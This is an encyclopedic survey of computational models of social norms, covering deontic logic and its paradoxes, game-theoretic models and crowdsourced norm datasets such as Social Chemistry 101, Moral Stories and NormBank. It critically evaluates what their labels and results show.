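# Computational models of social norms and moral rules of thumb

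## What a norm is and what formalising one involves

A social norm is a standard of conduct that the members of a group share. Norms forbid theft and breaking promises, and they also govern how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Many are unwritten. Computational models of social norms put these standards into a form that a computer can store, apply or learn: labelled sentences, logical formulas, strategies in a game, or patterns inside a model trained on text. Some researchers build these models to explain how human groups develop norms, and others to make software that behaves acceptably around people.

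*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" to illustrate its collection of 292,000 such sentences that online workers wrote. The sentence omits most of what a program would need to act on it. It doesn't specify whether the rule covers someone alone in a farmhouse, what happens to a person who ignores it, or whether a parent blending food for a sick child has done anything wrong. People usually fill these gaps without noticing. Formalising the norm means filling them explicitly, or building a system that can.

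Forbes and colleagues use "rule of thumb" (RoT) to mean a crowdworker's written judgement of an action. In ethics, the phrase means a rule that people follow because it usually gives the right answer, but that allows exceptions.

The models come from several research traditions. The oldest is deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers were comparing obligation with necessity by the tenth century, and Georg Henrik von Wright made the subject a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Thomas Schelling in 1960 and David Lewis in 1969 brought in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games in the 1980s helped start a line of agent-based simulation, in which many simple software agents interact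 and researchers observe which habits of conduct spread. Computer scientists who design systems of interacting agents also model norms, using categories borrowed from sociology and psychology, as *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* shows. The most recent tradition is language processing, which uses what people write about each other's behaviour.

### Norms, habits, conventions, laws and personal values

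The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a norm from a collective habit, such as brushing teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone in a town may do this, but nobody's brushing depends on anyone else's. Counting behaviour cannot distinguish norms from habits, and it can also miss norms that exist. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik people hunted alone and avoided receiving gifts. A norm of sharing explains this behaviour, because they were arranging their days so that nobody could call on them to reciprocate. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and wrongly concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

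A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which everyone gains if their actions fit together and there are several ways to make them fit. Once others drive on the right, self-interest is enough to make each driver do the same. For many social norms, self-interest is not enough. An early riser who wants to blend a smoothie at 5am has no selfish reason to wait just because her neighbours are keeping quiet. The norm against blending that early also has no equally good opposite, since few people would be happy with silence at noon and noise before dawn. However, the exact hour at which blending becomes acceptable does seem to be a convention.

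Philosophers dispute where the boundary between conventions and norms lies. Lewis's strict definition requires that everyone conform to a convention. Margaret Gilbert objected that a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few of its members still observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports this example and a deeper objection, that conventions concern how people should behave and Lewis's definition contains no "should". Lewis had tried to forestall such objections in his 1969 book by arguing that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see that others expect and prefer their conformity have a reason to conform and can expect reproach if they don't. Gilbert answered that such a tendency, even if it exists, does not show that normativity is part of what a convention is. The boundary between convention and habit is also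 disputed. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate her past and future selves. If so, always putting her keys in the same bowl may count as a convention.

Laws differ from norms mainly in how they come about and change. A legislature can amend a statute, but there is no simple procedure for amending a norm. Laws and norms often overlap, as with which side of the road people drive on, but a norm can outlast the matching law. If a town repealed its quiet-hours ordinance, running a blender at 5am could still be just as rude.

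The last related concept is the personal value, which the literature on expectations calls a personal normative belief. It is someone's own view of what people ought to do. In a study by Robyn Dawes, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of private opinions would have missed the standard that these landlords believed prevailed around them. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others in the group will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do. Tenants who privately don't mind the noise could all stay silent every morning because each wrongly believes that the others think they ought to.

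The term "moral norm" is less settled. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* finds that some researchers use it for social norms of high moral relevance, while others use it as a synonym for "social norm". Whether people treat moral rules differently from conventional ones is an empirical question.

### Obligation, permission, prohibition and sanction

Deontic logic offers a compact way to relate the basic terms. Take "it is obligatory that" as the starting point and write it OB. Let *p* stand for "she runs the blender at 5am", and let ¬ mean "not". The traditional definitions are then:

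- permitted: ¬OB ¬*p* (she has no obligation to refrain)
- prohibited: OB ¬*p* (she has an obligation to refrain)
- optional: ¬OB *p* and ¬OB ¬*p* (she has no obligation either way)

If obligations never conflict, everything obligatory is also permitted. The division of all conduct into obligatory, optional and prohibited depends on this condition. The scheme copies the logic of necessity and possibility, except that something obligatory may fail to happen, whereas anything necessary is true. A formalism for norms therefore has to be able to describe violations, such as a blender running when it is prohibited.

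"Rude" fits this scheme badly. The word evaluates an act, and someone can think an act rude without thinking that anyone has a duty to refrain from it. Translating the blender sentence as OB ¬*p* therefore makes it stricter. Ordinary moral talk also has many intermediate grades, such as "the least one can do" and "beyond the call of duty", which deontic logicians have tried to accommodate. A modeller who uses only the three basic terms leaves these grades out.

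A sanction is any social response that rewards or penalises conduct, from a frown to a fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and violence among the penalties. Under Axelrod's definition, a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they don't. A simulation can check this definition, which is a great advantage, but the definition seems too narrow. Anthropologists have described norms with no sanctions attached, and people often keep to a norm when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, which fear of punishment cannot explain. Punishment also doesn't always indicate a social norm. Someone may obey a ban on naked sunbathing only because of the penalty, regardless of what other bathers do.

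### Holding a norm and being right

"People in this building think it rude to run a blender at 5am" is a descriptive claim about norms, meaning a claim about what a group accepts. "It is wrong to run a blender at 5am" is a normative, or prescriptive, claim about the act itself. A careful survey could settle the first and leave the second open, because groups hold bad norms as well as good ones, including norms that discriminate against women and minorities. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, makes the same distinction for the word "morality", which can refer to what is good or bad or to what people judge to be good or bad. Cognitive science has mostly studied the latter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes morality in the normative sense as a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions, which a survey of actual people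 could not establish.

Not everyone thinks the gap is permanent. Barrett traces to the sociologist Émile Durkheim the view that what is moral is whatever a community agrees on. If so, a sufficiently good description of the community's norms would also answer the moral question. Moral realists reply that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and that a whole community can be mistaken about them. Computer models do not settle this dispute, but they make it easy to overlook, because a program trained on a million judgements prints "it is rude" whether its designers meant to report an opinion or to issue one. Forbes and colleagues said explicitly that they meant to report judgements, and only those from English-speaking cultures in North America.

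Researchers use "descriptive" in two senses. In social psychology, a "descriptive norm" is what people typically do and an "injunctive norm" is what they approve of, as *Why should I when no one else does?* explains. The two can differ. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people think noble, though far fewer register as donors. Forbes and colleagues call their rules of thumb descriptive, although each one records approval or disapproval and a psychologist would call it injunctive. Forbes and colleagues mean that the rule describes a culture's judgement without endorsing it.

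### Five questions to put to a formalism

A newcomer to a community faces much the same task as someone programming a model of its norms. She has to notice that some of the behaviour around her follows a rule, work out what the rule is, and find out when and to whom it applies and what happens to people who break it. These tasks, together with the problem of exceptions, give five questions for comparing any two formalisms.

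1. What conduct does the norm cover, and when? The blender sentence might concern one appliance at one hour, or any loud noise while other people sleep. Forbes and colleagues asked their writers to balance vagueness against specificity. Their example of a rule with the right breadth is that being selfish is rude; a rule about not sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother is too narrow.
2. Whom does it bind? Some norms apply to everyone and others only to people in a particular role. A tenant above a sleeping family is in a different position from a cook on the early shift in a hotel kitchen.
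3. What makes the norm in force? The candidates include widespread compliance, shared disapproval, mutual expectation and actual punishment. They can give different verdicts on the same building.
4. How do exceptions enter? Many norms are defeasible, which means that they hold by default and further information can override them. An exception also differs from a violation. The parent with the sick child and the tenant who simply wants a smoothie produce the same noise, and a model that records only noise will treat them alike.
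5. How can the norm be learned? The evidence may be what people state, what they do or how they react to each other. Behaviour alone can be thin evidence: silence at 5am is what one would hear in a building with a strict norm, and also in a building where nobody owns a blender.

Researchers disagree about how human minds hold norms, so modellers have no settled psychological account to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition sets out several proposals. One is that minds store norms as sentence-like rules. This would explain how specific norms can be, but if the rules were in a natural language such as English, infants and other animals could have no norms. Jonathan Birch proposes that people rely instead on causal models of the kind that guide skilled action. Matteo Colombo suggests that the brain's reward-learning systems hold norms implicitly, as maps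 of what different environments reward. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews think some norms may exist only in recurring patterns of interaction, without being represented in any individual mind. Each proposal has a rough counterpart among the computer models.

### Markov games and language models

Two formal tools recur in recent work. The first is the Markov game, a model in which several agents act step by step. At each step the game is in some state *s*, which describes everything relevant at that moment, and every agent *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ. The current state and the agents' actions determine the next state, possibly with some chance involved, and each agent receives its own reward *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), a number measuring how well that step went for it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, so the state must include anything from the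 past that still matters. An agent's policy specifies which action it takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each one. Agents usually look for policies that bring them as much reward as possible over the whole game.

Suppose Ana and Ben live in adjoining flats. Ana gains 2 from making a smoothie at 5am and 1 from making it at 8am. Blending at 5am wakes Ben, who loses 5. If Ben never reacts, Ana's best policy is to blend at 5am. Now suppose Ben can knock on the wall, which makes him lose 1 in effort and Ana lose 3 in embarrassment. If Ana expects the knock, blending early brings her 2 − 3 = −1, so she does better to wait. On a single morning, Ben has no reason to knock, because he is already awake and knocking only adds to his losses. Over many mornings, he does better to lose 1 by knocking once and avoid losing 5 a day afterwards, provided that Ana learns from it. The model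 lists states, actions, rewards and policies, but none of these is labelled "norm", so its designer has to decide whether the norm is Ana's waiting, Ben's readiness to knock, or the fit between the two.

The second piece is the language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the words that actually came next become more probable. The probability of a whole text *x* is the product of these next-word probabilities, *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) and so on, where the bar means "given". A first round of training on a very large body of general text produces a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job.

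Forbes and colleagues used this procedure to teach models about norms. They joined each situation, its labels and its rule of thumb into a single string and fine-tuned pre-trained models to predict the string piece by piece. Given a new situation, such a model can produce a judgement because it has learned which judgements tend to follow which situations in the workers' writing. No line in the program contains the blender norm, and a user who wanted to correct or delete it would have no obvious place to look, since the same parameters also produce the model's grammar and everything else it writes.

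## Rules of thumb written as labelled sentences

Forbes and colleagues had workers write the sentences for their models. They began with 104,000 one-line situations: 32,000 post titles from the Reddit forum r/confessions, 30,000 from r/amitheasshole (where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong), 30,000 sentences from the ROCStories collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 headlines from the Dear Abby advice column. Because they took only the titles of the Reddit posts, a worker would see a line such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account" without learning what the ex had done.

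Workers wrote one to five RoTs for each situation. Every RoT had to join a judgement ("it is rude") to an action ("running a blender at 5am"). It had to explain the basics of acceptable conduct, as one might to a five-year-old, and make sense without the situation. Each RoT for a situation also had to contain a distinct idea, so a worker could not write both that it is irresponsible to skip one's chores and that it is responsible to do them. About 260,000 of the 292,000 RoTs are unique strings, but the number of distinct norms must be lower, because "It's bad to smoke" and "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes" count as two strings.

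### The blender rule in twelve parts

In the next stage, workers broke each RoT down into attributes. There are 365,000 breakdowns, more than there are RoTs, because several workers labelled some of the same sentences. Forbes and colleagues count 12 attributes, apparently including the action, which the worker writes out in words. The table shows the attributes of the blender rule for the situation "Making a smoothie before my early shift while my flatmate sleeps". The situation and the answers are invented for illustration.

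| Attribute | Choices | Blender rule |
|---|---|---|
| Category of the RoT | morality or ethics; social norm; advice; "it is what it is" | social norm |
| Moral foundations | care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity, each paired with its opposite; any number or none | care/harm |
| Agreement with the RoT | five bands, from almost no one to nearly everyone | about 75–90% |
| Who should heed the RoT | any person in the situation | narrator |
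| Action | free text | running a blender at 5am |
| Agency | something one does, or something one experiences | does |
| Social judgement | very bad; bad; expected/OK; good; very good | bad |
| Agreement with that judgement | the same five bands | about 75–90% |
| Legality | legal; illegal but tolerated; illegal | legal, or tolerated where quiet hours apply |
| Cultural pressure | five steps, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | pressure against |
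| Person the action best fits | any person in the situation | narrator |
| Is that person doing it? | five steps, from explicitly not to explicitly | probably |

For the social judgement, workers had to record the verdict that the RoT expressed, even if they disagreed with it. They could express disagreement only by lowering their estimate of how many people agree. The scale avoids turning "rude" into a prohibition, but its middle value, "Expected/OK", covers both what society requires, such as wearing clothes, and what it merely allows. Anyone who wanted to recover obligations from the data would therefore have to look at cultural pressure as well. There is also no attribute for time or place, so the hour, which the blender rule depends on, appears only in the free text of the action.

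### Four rules about one punch

For the bare situation "Punching someone", Forbes and colleagues give one RoT, that it is unacceptable to injure a person. For "Punching a friend who stole from me" they give four:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rules against stealing and betrayal apply to the friend, and the other two apply to the narrator. Applying the betrayal rule also means interpreting the theft as a breach of trust, which it would not be if a stranger had done it. The narrator's two rules are compatible as written, because one is about hitting and the other is about a wish. Most readers will still feel that they conflict, and that the theft makes the punch more understandable but not acceptable.

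A reader cannot tell from the four sentences and their labels how much the theft excuses. Forbes and colleagues describe conflicting RoTs as the ingredients of moral dilemmas, but they give no method for ranking them. Formalisms that write norms as logical rules can attach explicit priorities. In one plot, Forbes and colleagues multiply social judgement (−2 to 2) by agreement (0 to 4), which gives every action a value between −8 and 8. They warn that this is for illustration only. It would also make a poor ranking, because "Injuring a person" would have the same score whether the friend had stolen a pen or the narrator's savings.

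The data also contain fewer conflicts than the punching example suggests. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, tried to use RoTs to predict how 30 frequent commenters on r/amitheasshole would judge particular situations. Most situations came with few RoTs, usually all supporting the same side, so they created the missing ones by reversing the judgement words. A model given only the situation scored 58.61 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, compared with 48.77 for random guessing. Adding each commenter's past comments raised the score to 60.83, and adding the RoTs as well raised it to 61.05. This last gain of 0.22 is small compared with the variation between runs, so the RoTs added almost nothing beyond the past comments.

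### Training a model to write rules

Forbes and colleagues call their trained models the Neural Norm Transformer, a name that covers several pre-trained language models fine-tuned on the same data. Let *s* be the situation, *r* the text of the RoT, *a* the text of the action and *b* the full set of labels, which divides into labels on the RoT (*b*ᵣ) and labels on the action (*b*ₐ). The probability of everything a worker might write about a situation then splits into two factors:

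*p*(*r*, *a*, *b* | *s*) = *p*(*a*, *b*ₐ | *r*, *b*ᵣ, *s*) × *p*(*r*, *b*ᵣ | *s*)

The second factor concerns which RoT the situation calls for and how it should be labelled. The first concerns which action the RoT contains, which is close to copying, because anyone who has read "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" can write down "running a blender at 5am". Forbes and colleagues therefore replaced the first factor with a harder task, *p*(*a*, *b*ₐ | *s*), in which the model sees only the situation. This gives two models, one for RoTs and one for actions, and their training does not make their outputs for the same situation agree.

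Each model practised five tasks at once. For RoTs they were:

- *p*(*r* | *s*): write a RoT for the situation.
- *p*(*b*ᵣ | *s*): predict the labels without writing the RoT.
- *p*(*r* | *s*, *b*ᵣ): write a RoT that fits labels supplied in advance.
- *p*(*b*ᵣ | *s*, *r*): label a RoT that already exists.
- *p*(*r*, *b*ᵣ | *s*): choose the labels and write a RoT to match.

The action model had the same five, with *a* and *b*ₐ in place of *r* and *b*ᵣ. Writing to supplied labels is the hardest. Given the smoothie situation and the label "good", the model would have to write a favourable judgement, perhaps that it is considerate to use a quiet appliance, instead of the more obvious criticism.

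Human judges rated the relevance of the RoTs on a scale from 1 to 3. When the labels were given in advance, RoTs from Google's T5 averaged 2.77 and those from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL averaged 2.65. A RoT drawn at random from the data averaged 1.20, and reusing the RoT from the most similar training situation scored 2.00. A copy of GPT-2 XL trained on Social Chemistry alone, without pre-training, scored 1.35, barely better than the random draw. The corpus could teach a model what a RoT looks like, but the knowledge of which rule fits which situation came largely from pre-training on general text.

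Obeying the labels proved harder than being relevant. The next table gives the scores, from 0 to 1, for matching the supplied labels.

| Label | Random draw | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Moral foundations | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Category | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Social judgement | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Agreement with the RoT | 0.41 | 0.38 |
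| Agreement with the judgement | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Is the person doing it? | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The high scores on agency, moral foundations and legality are less impressive than they seem, since a random draw does nearly as well, presumably because most of the actions in the data are voluntary and legal. GPT-2 XL's largest gain over the random draw was on whether the person is doing the action, where the random score was almost zero and the model's was still low. It about doubled the random score on the judgement and the cultural pressure, but still got roughly half of them wrong. T5 wrote the most relevant rules but matched the requested judgement less often than GPT-2 XL did (0.41 against 0.51), so a system can produce a rule that seems apt while getting its verdict wrong. These results are for models from 2019 and 2020 and are little evidence of what current models can do with the same task.

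### Fifty thousand headlines

As a demonstration, Forbes and colleagues had the GPT-2 XL version write RoTs and labels for 50,000 political news headlines from 2018. They then correlated the labels with ratings of each outlet's political leaning and factual reliability. They report that the results "strongly corroborate" earlier work on moral foundations theory, which holds that people on the left give most weight to care and fairness, while people on the right weigh these more evenly with loyalty, authority and sanctity.

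The correlations mostly run in the expected directions. Headlines from left-leaning outlets drew more labels for fairness (a correlation of 0.050) and care (0.033), and those from right-leaning outlets drew more for loyalty (0.026) and sanctity (0.014). Authority showed no significant relation. But the correlations are tiny. The largest in the study, between left-leaning outlets and RoTs in the morality category, is 0.069. Squaring it shows that the two measures share about half of one per cent of their variation. With 50,000 headlines, even a correlation of 0.01 will usually be statistically significant, so significance shows only that the relation is unlikely to be exactly zero.

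The study also does not exclude the simpler explanation that outlets cover different topics. A headline about a court case may prompt a RoT about fairness wherever it appears. The evidence is consistent with a faint difference in the moral vocabulary that the model attaches to left and right outlets. "Strongly" overstates that difference, and the labels would be useless for telling where a particular headline came from.

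### What the labels measure

Forbes and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the theory of social norms between prescriptive norms, about what one ought to do, and descriptive norms, which they explain as what one is socially influenced to do. They used legality to represent prescriptive norms and cultural pressure to represent descriptive norms. Neither pairing works well. Their own example of a legal action is coughing without covering one's mouth, which the law permits but one clearly ought not to do. Cultural pressure ranges from a culture frowning on an action to promoting it, so it measures approval and disapproval, which social psychologists call injunctive norms.

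As a result, no attribute records how often people perform an action. A standard that everyone endorses would get much the same labels whether or not anyone followed it. This is a serious gap for anyone who accepts Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, which requires empirical expectations as well as normative ones. The two labels are still useful if described more plainly. Plots by Forbes and colleagues show many actions that workers judged morally good or bad but left to personal discretion, and others they judged neutral but felt strong pressure about. This difference would not be visible in a dataset with only a scale from good to bad.

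The agreement figures need more care because they are guesses, not poll results. A worker read the RoT and guessed what portion of people would agree, the kind of guess that Dawes's landlords got wrong about one another. Forbes and colleagues checked how guesses vary by having 50 workers label each of 400 RoTs. Women and city residents tended to guess higher agreement than men and rural residents. The effects were small, but the recorded consensus depends partly on who did the guessing.

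The guesses are poor evidence of consensus but reasonable evidence of normative expectations, so it might be better to use them to study the latter. This would require many guesses per RoT from members of a single group. Most RoTs have only one guess, and the question refers to "people" in general.

Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that their workers were restricted to North America, but the group was narrow in other ways too. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Almost two-thirds had no children, and people with a baby may well judge noise at 5am differently. A RoT does not include any of this information, so "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" reads as a rule for everybody. So would a sentence about kissing acquaintances on the cheek, although Forbes and colleagues say the acceptability of that greeting varies drastically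 between cultures.

### Stories, chatbots and settings

Later datasets kept the written rule but changed the text around it. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave workers norms from Social Chemistry, asked them to write seven-sentence stories, and kept 12,000 of the results. Each story has a norm, a situation, an intention, and two ways of carrying out the intention, one that respects the norm and one that breaks it, each with a consequence. In one story the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour, which leaves her exhausted, or let her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control.

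The intention is the important addition because it lets a story include an acceptable way of getting what the person wanted. That is more useful to a system that has to act than a RoT, which states what is wrong with an action. Emelin and colleagues found that a classifier could distinguish the action that followed the norm from the one that broke it 84% of the time from the action alone, and 92% of the time when it was also given the norm. When models wrote the actions themselves, judges found that only 66% followed or broke the norm as instructed. This rose to 89% with a procedure that predicted the consequence of a first attempt, used that prediction to rewrite the action, and picked the best candidates with classifiers.

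Accuracy in the classification task reached 99% when the model could also see the consequences. It stayed at 98 to 99% when the consequences were the only extra information, because the writers had given good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones. Emelin and colleagues defend this pattern as mostly true to life, but a system trained on these stories has little chance to learn that people can suffer for keeping a norm, as when someone reports a colleague's fraud and loses friends over it. Emelin and colleagues also left out controversial norms and limited each story to one norm, so the stories never present conflicting rules.

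Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) also collected conflicting RoTs in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. They put opinion questions from Reddit to three chatbots of the time and had three workers independently write a RoT about each reply, which produced 99,000 distinct RoTs for 38,000 exchanges. In one exchange, a chatbot answers a question about illegal marijuana by claiming to smoke it for anxiety. The reply goes against the rules that it is bad to use harmful substances and that breaking the law is wrong, but it fits the rules that trying recreational drugs is okay and that people should be able to use any treatment that works. Workers recorded whether the reply agreed with each RoT, so the corpus keeps both sets of rules.

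A chatbot's reply can also be unobjectionable by itself but wrong as an answer. One chatbot, asked about its latest romantic interest, replied that it had discovered how much it loved its sister. A model trained on Social Chemistry, whose situations are single lines, did worse on such exchanges, with only 64% of its RoTs well formed, compared with 89% for the best model of the same type trained on the new corpus.

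Ziems and colleagues added a five-point label for how severe it is to break a rule. This is a step towards ranking rules, although each rule's severity stays the same in every situation. They also asked workers what share of people worldwide would agree with each RoT, which is a hard question for workers located in the United States. Human estimates correlated with the reference labels at only 0.17 for global consensus and 0.30 for severity. A fine-tuned model reached 0.44 and 0.59, perhaps because it had learned how the workers tended to answer as a group, while each person had only their own habits to go on. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports a similar advantage for AI models over individual people, but predicting the typical answer doesn't establish that it is correct.

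*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) made the largest change of format by reversing the order of work. Its workers started from a behaviour and a setting, then had to find conditions under which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The conditions cover people's roles, their attributes such as age, what else they are doing, and the surroundings. For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista on shift. The resulting 155,000 norms have an average of 2.63 conditions each.

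NormBank can therefore store exceptions as separate entries. One entry might label running a blender at 5am as unexpected for a tenant in a block of flats, and another might label it as expected for a cook in a hotel kitchen. The exceptions don't follow from simpler facts in any regular way. For example, it is usually okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Someone has to write that case down, or a model has to generalise to it from similar ones. A classifier trained on NormBank correctly labelled new combinations of setting and behaviour 75% of the time.

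The labels mix what people ought to do with what they usually do, because "expected" means either required by duty or very probable, and "unexpected" means either forbidden or very improbable. Whistling in a lift and wearing a wedding dress on a bus might both be labelled unexpected, though probably only the whistling would annoy anyone. Quality is also a concern, because when other people checked the human-written situations, a majority judged only 55% to be fully correct. Some of the disagreement arose because workers knew different things. One knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at the Cambodian New Year, while another did not and marked it as unexpected.

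### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Social Chemistry, but now more often as material for experiments on existing models than as the models' main source of knowledge about norms. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) took RoTs labelled for fairness and cheating and used GPT-5 mini to expand the short situations into scenarios of about 250 words and to write reversed RoTs that recommend breaking the norm. They then fine-tuned three models of 9 to 12 billion parameters on either the original or the reversed RoTs.

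The unmodified LLaMA model's responses were self-consistent and matched the reference norm in 90.3% of cases. Fine-tuning on the norm-following RoTs lowered this figure to 67.4%. Other language models did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the drop is large. This model, at least, had already learned most of what it could from the RoTs through its general training, and the brief fine-tuning did more harm than good. Fine-tuning on the reversed RoTs lowered the figure to 18.9% and changed the model's justifications. In a set of dilemmas about secrets and favouritism, human coders classed 85% of its reasons as self-interested, such as protecting a reputation. The reversed scenarios were also more than twice as long as the originals and had a much larger vocabulary, which may explain part of the effect.

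Nguyen and colleagues say they selected RoTs with more than 75% agreement "by annotators". In Social Chemistry that figure is a worker's guess at how much of the public agrees, but they seem to have read it as a count of workers who agreed. Their claim that the dataset encodes the confrontational, justice-seeking norms of r/amitheasshole is only partly right, because Forbes and colleagues discarded the forum's verdicts and used its titles as prompts. Paid workers supplied the judgements, though Reddit influenced which quarrels the data cover. That selection is a real bias, since nearly 60% of the situations came from the two Reddit forums.

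Other recent work moves away from the one-line rule, often because of the weaknesses already described:

- *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) has 9,000 questions on only nine norms or conflicts between norms, each set in a scene with objects. Its designers preferred many questions per norm to a wide range of norms, so that they could compare the effects of each one.
- *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) uses 3,023 detailed dilemmas from a Danish podcast together with the solutions that its panel proposed. It argues that a fixed list of answers cannot capture how far norms depend on the situation.
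- *NormViz* (2026) tests reasoning about norms from different cultures with images as well as text. To keep test norms out of the training data, its designers had to ask a language model whether two differently worded sentences expressed the same rule, a problem that any collection of free-text norms will have.
- *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) evaluates second-order social reasoning and draws on research into pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their own group thinks.

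*SCENE* (2026) departs furthest from the original format because it gives the model no rule. The model joins a simulated group chat whose other members follow a hidden norm, for example that friends answer bad news with a joke. It has to work out the norm from what the others write and how they react to its mistakes.

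## Norms written as logical rules with exceptions

The four RoTs about punching a thieving friend come with no method for reaching a verdict, but logic provides one. Its inference rules are fixed, so a reader who doubts a conclusion can trace it to the premise that produced it and change that premise. Someone has to write the premises first, though, and everyday norms are awkward to state as premises because people break them and most have exceptions.

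### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operator OB to the ordinary logic of "not", "or" and "if". Permission is still ¬OB ¬*p* and prohibition is still OB ¬*p*. Two axioms govern how obligations combine:

- Axiom K: OB(*p* → *q*) → (OB *p* → OB *q*). If it ought to be that *p* brings *q* with it, and *p* ought to be the case, then *q* ought to be the case too.
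- Axiom D: OB *p* → ¬OB ¬*p*. Nobody has an obligation to do something and also an obligation to refrain from it.

The logic is usually interpreted in terms of all the ways the world could be, some of which are ideal worlds, where everything happens as it should. OB *p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, and *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one. Axiom D then means that there is at least one ideal world. If the blender norm is a prohibition, no blender runs at 5am in any ideal world.

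This interpretation has strange consequences. In Ross's paradox, someone who must post a letter must also "post it or burn it", since any world in which she posts it is one in which she does one or the other. The free choice paradox is the opposite kind of failure. Nearly everyone infers "you may have an apple" from "you may have an apple or a banana", but the inference is not valid in SDL. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) uses both paradoxes as test items.

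A more serious problem concerns what people should do after breaking a norm. Nobody breaks norms in an ideal world, so we can learn little about apologies from ideal worlds.

### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
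4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has broken another obligation. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that formalisations in SDL and similar systems tend to make the sentences inconsistent or make one follow from the others.

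Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most natural translation is OB *g*, OB(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → OB ¬*t*, and ¬*g*. The derivation continues as follows:

5. OB *g* → OB *t*, from 2 and axiom K.
6. OB *t*, from 1 and 5.
7. OB ¬*t*, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬OB ¬*t*, from 6 and axiom D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Rewriting sentence 2 as *g* → OB *t* blocks line 5 but makes the sentence redundant. In ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so *g* → OB *t* follows from the fact that Jones stays at home. Rewriting sentence 3 as OB(¬*g* → ¬*t*) also avoids the contradiction, but that formula follows from OB *g*, because in every ideal world Jones goes and "if he does not go" never applies. OB(¬*g* → *t*) follows for the same reason, so the rewritten sentence no longer gives Jones any guidance on what to do if he stays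 at home.

Line 6 is about a world in which Jones behaves well and line 7 is about one in which he has already let his neighbours down, but SDL has only one operator for both. This limitation matters in practice because a household robot that has just woken the neighbours needs to work out what to do next.

### Conditional obligation

One repair is to make obligation conditional from the start. Dyadic deontic logic uses a two-place operator, OB(*q* | *p*), meaning "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". Instead of dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal, it ranks them. OB(*q* | *p*) is true when *q* holds in all the best worlds among those where *p* holds. A plausible ranking for Jones, from best to worst, is:

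1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and says nothing.
4. He stays at home after saying he would come.

He ought to go because he goes in the best world overall. OB(*t* | *g*) is true because he tells them in the best world where he goes, and OB(¬*t* | ¬*g*) is true because he says nothing in the best world where he stays at home. These obligations are all consistent with his staying at home. They are also independent, because reordering the list can make any one of them false while leaving the others true.

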